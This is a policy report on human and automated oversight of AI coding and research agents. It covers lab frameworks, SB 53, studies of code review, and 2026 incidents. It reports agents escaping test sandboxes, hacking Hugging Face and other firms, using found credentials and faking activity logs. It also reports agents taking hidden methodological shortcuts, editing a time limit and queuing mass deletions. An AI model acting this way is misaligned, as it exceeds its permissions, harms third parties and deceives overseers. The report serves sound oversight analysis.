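For models beyond the threshold, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. This would give overseers far more evidence than most companies have, but the policy does not specify how many people would check what the AI flags, or how quickly. An outside expert must also review any Risk Report on such a model if redactions prevent readers from judging the risk.

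The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must also agree.

Anthropic may depart from practices described in a Risk Report, including monitoring, without a waiver if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, usually in the next Risk Report. Outsiders might therefore learn of weaker monitoring up to six months after it began. The company also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

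### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. It set two levels for AI that improves AI. At the "High" level, a model would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer could. At the "Critical" level, it could fully automate AI research, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Monitoring by people and software was one of several ways to argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. A staff group advised on safeguards, but the company's leadership made the decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

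Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. It extended them to large-scale internal use of models that had reached a critical level of ability in AI research. A corporate governance body judged whether each safety case was good enough.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
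|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about internal agents | Public reports on monitoring and risk | Assessment of significant internal agents | Safety case before some large-scale internal use |
| Trigger for stricter measures | Replacement of research staff, or doubled progress | "High" or "Critical" capability | Critical level of ability in AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust | Company leadership, on staff advice | Corporate governance body |

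Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone, so the older OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts are a better guide to how those companies structured their rules than to the exact terms they apply today. In all three documents, the company itself judges whether a model has reached the trigger. None limits how many agents one person may supervise or requires the company to test whether its overseers catch mistakes.

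Anthropic's policy has also become less binding. Before February 2026, the company committed to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI finds the new reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

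### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer that breaks its published promises faces little risk of federal punishment. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties, so it cannot replace the fines available under state law. However, developers have begun to let outsiders see more of their internal operations.

Anthropic has given a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's to evaluate its systems. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the team to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

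OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could examine whether the company's framework is any good, for example by checking whether anyone acts on the alerts that internal monitoring produces. An Illinois auditor only has to establish whether the company followed the framework. In Passi and Singh's vocabulary, the evaluators may have knowledge and observation, but the published terms give them no control. They can criticise a badly supervised agent but cannot stop it, so they are not overseers of the agents.

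The terms on redaction matter a great deal because they affect what readers can check. Readers of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic cannot check its reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment, though this is better than having to trust the developer's. The arrangements are also voluntary, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties but does not require it to give them access.

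### Disclosure or a fixed standard

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In 2025, for example, a legislature might reasonably have required a person to approve every command an agent ran. By late 2026, agents could do tasks so long that the same rule would have led mostly to hurried approvals. A developer can revise its framework in weeks, and other companies can copy whatever works.

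A second argument is that governments do not yet know enough to write a good standard. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose how well they work, while the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as unfinished and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

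When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Once these practices are law, a company can no longer quietly drop one when a competitor gets ahead. But the law does little to improve the supervision of agents at companies that already follow them.

The main objection to SB 53 is that the company sets the standard it has to meet. A large developer that decided to stop having people review its agents' code could change its framework, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and comply with the law throughout. The state can punish it for breaking its framework but not for choosing a weak one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it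 back, and SB 53 leaves that decision to the developers.

These laws may also encourage developers to make vague commitments. A developer that promises a review within four hours risks a penalty whenever a reviewer is late, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate monitoring". New York's requirement for detail could reduce this problem, as could an auditor who publicly complains that a framework is too vague to test. The fines probably won't, because California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can incur it. The legislature reduced that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill.

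Secrecy also weakens the argument from evidence, because the information most relevant to internal agents goes to the state in confidential summaries, which researchers and rival companies cannot learn from directly. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. But the state could publish how often people review internal agents' work, or how many alerts go unread, without revealing much sensitive detail.

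A law can combine disclosure with a minimum standard. It could let developers choose their monitoring tools but require that serious alerts about an internal agent go to a named person with the power to stop it. Illinois has already added a fixed duty, the annual audit, to a framework that the company writes. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports on a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

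## Oversight of agents that run code

A person can supervise a coding agent by setting its permissions beforehand, agreeing a plan with it, watching it work or reviewing the result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found all four among 17 developers who use agents in their jobs. The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched their agents work.

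### Four places to supervise

The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, and 12 used agents daily. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so the four-part division partly reflects the questions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add refunds to an online shop's payment service. She can catch different mistakes at each point:

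| Where she supervises | What she can catch | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Actions she foresaw, such as deleting payment records | Faulty code that the agent writes with permitted tools |
| Plan | A misunderstanding, such as refunding a whole order when the customer returned one item | Departures from the plan, and decisions it left open |
| Run | An agent that is stuck or has strayed from the task | Subtle errors, and anything faster than she can read |
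| Result | Faults in the code before customers use it | Damage the agent did while it was working |

Some developers put a lot of work into permissions, including one who kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another left the default settings unchanged. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had configured.

At the planning stage, the programmers broke jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. One had learned to do this after an agent lost track of an important technical decision it had made hours earlier and decided differently in another part of the project. The hard part was judging how much to spell out, because agents often miss requirements that any programmer would consider obvious.

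Most participants in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues never deliberately read the agent's reasoning during a run. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so they stopped it and started again. The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. That explanation would not apply to a two-day job, which the study did not cover.

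The developers reviewed code more or less carefully depending on its purpose. One read and approved every line of code for serious systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. Besides trusting plans and test results, they skimmed the agent's summaries and deferred to it on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

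Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these shortcuts are or how many faults get through.

### Approval prompts and their substitutes

An approval prompt shows a person a command and waits for her to approve it, so it depends on her attention. A sandbox limits what the agent's code can access, so it depends on those limits being what the developer thinks they are. An automated check is a second program, often a model, that reads each command and allows or blocks it, so it depends on how well that program recognises dangerous commands.

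Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence that they approve without checking, since most of the commands are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read the plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

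Anthropic also ran the kind of planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

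Having a person approve the commands that passed the check would barely have helped. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in a test environment, and someone protecting her own company's database might pay more attention, but she would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the check.

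Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks this is because they have moved from approving each action to active monitoring. That may be true of some of them, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly trying to get the job done properly. On Anthropic's interface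 for outside developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

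The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. On this evidence, a law requiring human approval of every command would protect people less than an automated check without human review.

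### When output doubles

If approval during the run is weak, more depends on reviewing the result. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when developers first adopted AI and kept rising with use. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

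The number of changes per reviewer doubled too. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while automated review rose to 84%. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. If output exactly doubled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 in every 100 to 64 in every 200.

Yet the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing people, or human review may never have caught many serious faults. Some faults may also remain undiscovered, since a company only reverses a change when somebody notices a problem. The result is reassuring about everyday bugs, but it is little evidence about the risk of a rare, very expensive failure. He and colleagues also caution that developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect on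 output is uncertain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had visibly helped to write the code. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so review may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI helped to write it.

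If the company that He and colleagues studied had been required to have a person review every change, it would have had to hire more reviewers, accept less output, or comply by approving changes quickly, as its reviewers were already doing.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had entered other companies' real systems during tests of their hacking ability.

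OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work on very difficult test exercises separately and without internet access. They got out of their sandbox, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

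OpenAI already ran automated monitors over the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not applied them to these tests, where they could have caught the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it first disclosed its role on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had also left off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

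People had also received warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed that agents had reached the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired and rebuilt the affected service. The leaders handling that problem did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

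OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion. The most serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough for the intrusion, which unfolded over days, but not for a script that wipes a database in seconds. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. It has also tightened its sandboxes and held back its largest planned training run.

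OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The models therefore took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first:

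- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and nobody noticed until July. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything either.

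A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added an automated check that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor each run continuously. Alerts only help if staff take them seriously, and in a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

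Meta's case also involved Irregular. Meta said in a statement carried by Shepparton News that a misconfiguration by the testing company had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta was still investigating in mid-September and had promised to publish more when it finished, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

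### Whether SB 53 required a report

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the OpenAI incident met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. Three of the four categories require serious harm, which did not occur. The fourth covers deception of the developer, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

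When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text in AGORA's archive excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox.

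Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But an incident can demonstrate a risk without causing the harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had directed and evaded their developer's control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

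The argument that OpenAI had to report is therefore stronger than it was in July, though still open to dispute. California's Office of Emergency Services has taken the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the faked logs. The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack.

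Anthropic and Meta have a much easier case because their models used connections that people had left open by mistake, and neither company has described its model deceiving it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

Even a compulsory report might not have revealed much. It has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and it is exempt from public records requests. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to send a report, and by then it had voluntarily published more than the law requires. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*, so a hacked company need not wait for the developer. But the portal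 is little help to a company that hasn't noticed the hack, and the two companies in Anthropic's case had not.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt. Their proposal would cover all of the July incidents.

### What a duty for code would cover

A duty of human oversight for coding agents could leave most actions alone and concentrate on irreversible actions, live systems, credentials and network access.

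Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions it sampled were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that needed a person's approval for each irreversible action would stop about eight times in 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough because Claude did the classifying and looked at each action in isolation, so it could have missed harmless-looking steps that together have a permanent effect. A developer could reduce the number of stops by keeping backups or delaying deletions.

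Live systems need separate protection because even a reversible change may hurt customers before someone reverses it. One of Anthropic's agents tried to shut down processes on a huge scale and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A duty to protect live systems would require the agent to work on a copy and a named person to decide when its changes go live.

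An agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine how far its mistakes can spread. Another of Anthropic's agents was assigned to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to use a role with full administrative control. A developer should give an agent the narrowest access that the task needs and have a person approve any increase. These limits are not enough, because OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials that they had found online. The duty would also have to forbid agents from using any credential that nobody had assigned to them, and require monitoring for such use.

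Agents should have no network access by default, and someone should check before each run that the connection is closed. Anthropic and Meta both had an open connection that should have been shut. When a task needs the internet, the agent can be limited to a list of approved destinations. Such a list could have stopped a third Anthropic agent, which tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. The automated check blocked that attempt too.

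The duty would have to apply to internal use and testing as well as products. Developers sometimes have good reason to remove a model's filters for a test, but they should then have to add monitoring and put someone on call who can stop the run. Automated checks could handle routine commands. People would decide a few requests per run, each with an explanation of the proposed action and its consequences. They might then examine those requests as critically as Claude Code's users examine plans.

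## Oversight of agents that conduct research

Agents that do research also write and run code, so the limits on credentials, live systems and network access apply to them too. But an agent can stay inside its sandbox, delete nothing and still reach a wrong conclusion. Other researchers may then rely on that conclusion in their own work, and a frontier developer may rely on it when building its next model.

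### The right answer from one fly

Passi and Singh followed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory work in a way that scientists would accept. The team turned pieces of its own work into repeatable tasks, such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a results file. The researchers ran the agents under fixed conditions, without anyone watching continuously, and reviewed the outputs and logs afterwards.

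One task used videos of fruit flies near a small LED that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average within each fly first and then across the group:

$$\bar v_{\text{on}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar v_{i,\text{on}}$$

where *N* is the number of flies and the term inside the sum is the average speed of fly *i* while the light was on. The calculation for "off" is the same.

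One agent skipped the step for individual flies and used a single fly with a lot of labelled data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and counted as correct. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

Suppose five flies move at 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 millimetres per second, and an agent takes the shortcut of using the third fly's speed for all five. It gets the correct average, 10, but loses the differences between the flies. Anyone who then calculated how certain the result was would be far too confident, because five copies of one fly do not vary. In the next batch, the agent might pick the fly that moves at 4 and get the average wrong as well.

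### Method and working

Passi and Singh explain the failure by distinguishing a method from an agent's working. A method is an agreed way of doing a task, often one that scientists have validated, which lets others trust, reproduce or dispute the result. An agent's working is the route it took, including any guesses and shortcuts that do not show in the output. The project's lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, described the fly result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

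A correct answer is good evidence of a sound method only if an unsound method would probably have given a wrong answer. Suppose an agent does 100 runs. In 70 it uses a sound method, and all of them pass. In the other 30 it takes a shortcut, and 10 of them pass by luck. One in eight of the 80 passing runs then used an unsound method. Real research is even harder to check than the fly benchmark because there is no known answer to compare the result with.

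Software has a similar problem. In METR (2025), an agent's code for a small set of real programming tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to how often their code fails review today.

An agent can also get a result by removing a constraint. In 2024, Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. Passi and Singh recount that when some experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

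The time limit was in code that the system could edit, and changing the limit was one way to finish, so the change need not have involved any intent to deceive. But a scientist comparing two techniques on equal running time would have been misled if she had read only the finished paper. It would have been safer for the computing cluster to enforce the limit, where the system could not change it.

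### What a supervisor has to inspect

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical, so a supervisor has to know where a fault would show. Ryo demonstrated this with a task in which the agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (in the air) or "stance" (on the ground). The analysis has five steps:

1. Software records the position of each leg tip in every video frame.
2. The agent converts position into velocity.
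3. It smooths the velocity, because the raw signal is so jagged that the labels would flicker.
4. It labels the leg as swinging above a threshold of 20 millimetres per second and as standing below it.
5. It keeps only the labels from periods when a second file shows that the fly was walking. A leg that moves during grooming is not taking a step.

Ryo's first check is a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and requires knowing how flies walk.

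A plot can look fine even when its labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one frame, and the code will still run without errors. If a leg switches between swing and stance every ten frames, the shift mislabels one frame in ten. The average step length would not change, but a measurement of how quickly the leg responds to a flash of light would be off by one frame. Whether the error matters depends on what the scientist wants to know, which the agent may not have been told.

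A supervisor therefore needs to see which data the agent used and left out, what it did to the data and in what order, and where the data passed between tools. She also needs to know whether the agent changed any limits and how many analyses it tried before the one it reported. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. Passi and Singh want developers to build interfaces that let a user click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Running the same analysis on fresh data is also a good test, since the shortcut with one fly would probably have failed on a second batch.

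She can also specify the method beforehand, though the laboratory team disagreed about how much detail to give. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble what the scientists had already worked out.

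Detailed instructions are a problem for a benchmark but an advantage for oversight, because departures from a written method are easier to spot. In a small experiment, however, the agent used more computing with the most detailed prompt, though it did slightly worse with the least detailed one. Writing out every detail also takes time, and in exploratory research nobody may know the right method yet.

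Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory and show how such failures happen, but not how often. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations treat a departure from the accepted method as a reportable incident, even without a security breach or data loss. That definition would have covered the fly analysis, which a definition based on harm would have missed.

### Ordering materials and running equipment

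The agents in the fly study worked on recorded data, so the scientists could discard a bad analysis and run it again. An agent that orders materials or runs laboratory equipment can use up samples and money that the laboratory cannot recover. If the agents in the fly study had also controlled the LED and recorded the wrong flash times, reanalysing the videos would not have helped, and the laboratory would have had to repeat the experiment with new flies.

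When an agent runs laboratory experiments, more of the supervision has to happen before it acts. A scientist could approve the protocol before the agent handles any samples, and the equipment could enforce limits on temperature, volume and speed that the agent cannot change. A trial run with water or another harmless substitute would reveal some mistakes before they could do harm. The stop button also needs careful design, because halting a heated reaction halfway could be more dangerous than letting it cool under control.

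When an agent places orders, the danger may lie in a combination of purchases. A reviewer who sees only one request at a time could approve several ordinary chemicals that are hazardous together. To recognise the hazard, the reviewer needs the full list, its purpose and enough expertise. A spending limit would prevent expensive mistakes, but it would not stop a dangerous order that costs little.

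### How much people still steer AI research

Agents that do AI research mostly work on a developer's own code and computers, often using unreleased models. Because their main product is the next model, their use is mostly internal, and the public learns little about it until a release. The best evidence about human involvement therefore comes from the companies and from evaluators they have given access.

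Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the figures. By September, AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, but 88.1% of changes still needed people to set the direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite core parts. The remaining 11.9% counted as "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

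This is good evidence that people were present for most of the work, but weaker evidence that they were overseeing it. Someone who tells an agent to try again four times has steered it, but may not understand what it did. The "fully autonomous" changes could also include one in which a single sentence from a researcher was decisive.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace, for example because new ideas are getting harder to find. The company's position may also have changed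 in the weeks between the two accounts.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

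Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index still shows why outsiders need some view of internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

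Who makes the decisions has to be measured separately from the pace of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own figure from September. The 26% is not comparable with Google DeepMind's 11.9%, because leading a piece of research is different from finishing a code change with few instructions. Anthropic published its figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Publishing the figure with the oversight measures is useful because a rising share of AI-led work is more worrying if oversight is getting worse.

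Anthropic's stricter safeguards depend on such measures. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

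### What faster research does to supervision

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to calculate that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR and had no part in the Anthropic study.

Capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training, *K*, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, *A*. Their growth rates therefore add up:

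$$g_{\text{total}}=g_A+g_K$$

If computing power and algorithms normally grow at the same rate *g*, total growth is 2*g*. Doubling it to 4*g* without buying computers any faster requires algorithms to improve at 3*g*, three times their usual rate. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

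$$L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

If *E* is unchanged, improving algorithms *m* times as fast takes *m*² times as much labour. Improving them 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

The tenfold figure is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and METR's doubts about surveys make the figure's agreement with staff estimates less reassuring. A more controlled measurement is under way. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two AI models, so it cannot show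 how much either helps compared with working without AI.

Cotra suggests imagining that each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This comparison understates the difficulty for an overseer, who has more work to review but no extra days to think about it. A researcher who used to spend four hours a week checking her results would need 40 hours a week to check ten times as many with the same care.

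Anthropic's staff are already short of time to read their agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have sensibly responded by building tools to monitor agents, but those tools will reveal only the problems their builders thought to look for.

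### How errors pass into later models

A mistake in AI research can change how the next model behaves. Suppose an agent writes the automatic grader that rewards a new model during training on scientific tasks, and the grader checks only whether the final number is within tolerance, as the fly benchmark did. The grader will reward any shortcut that happens to produce an acceptable number, so the new model learns to take more shortcuts. If the developer then uses that model to write the next grader, the model may well repeat the mistake.

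If an agent also writes the tests for the new model, it could make the same mistake in them, and the model would pass. 虎嗅网 describes a similar problem, in which AI that grades itself on stand-in measures exploits gaps in the rules while its real ability declines. Correcting a faulty plot takes an afternoon, but removing a habit from a trained model may require retraining it, and by then other agents may have used the model for weeks.

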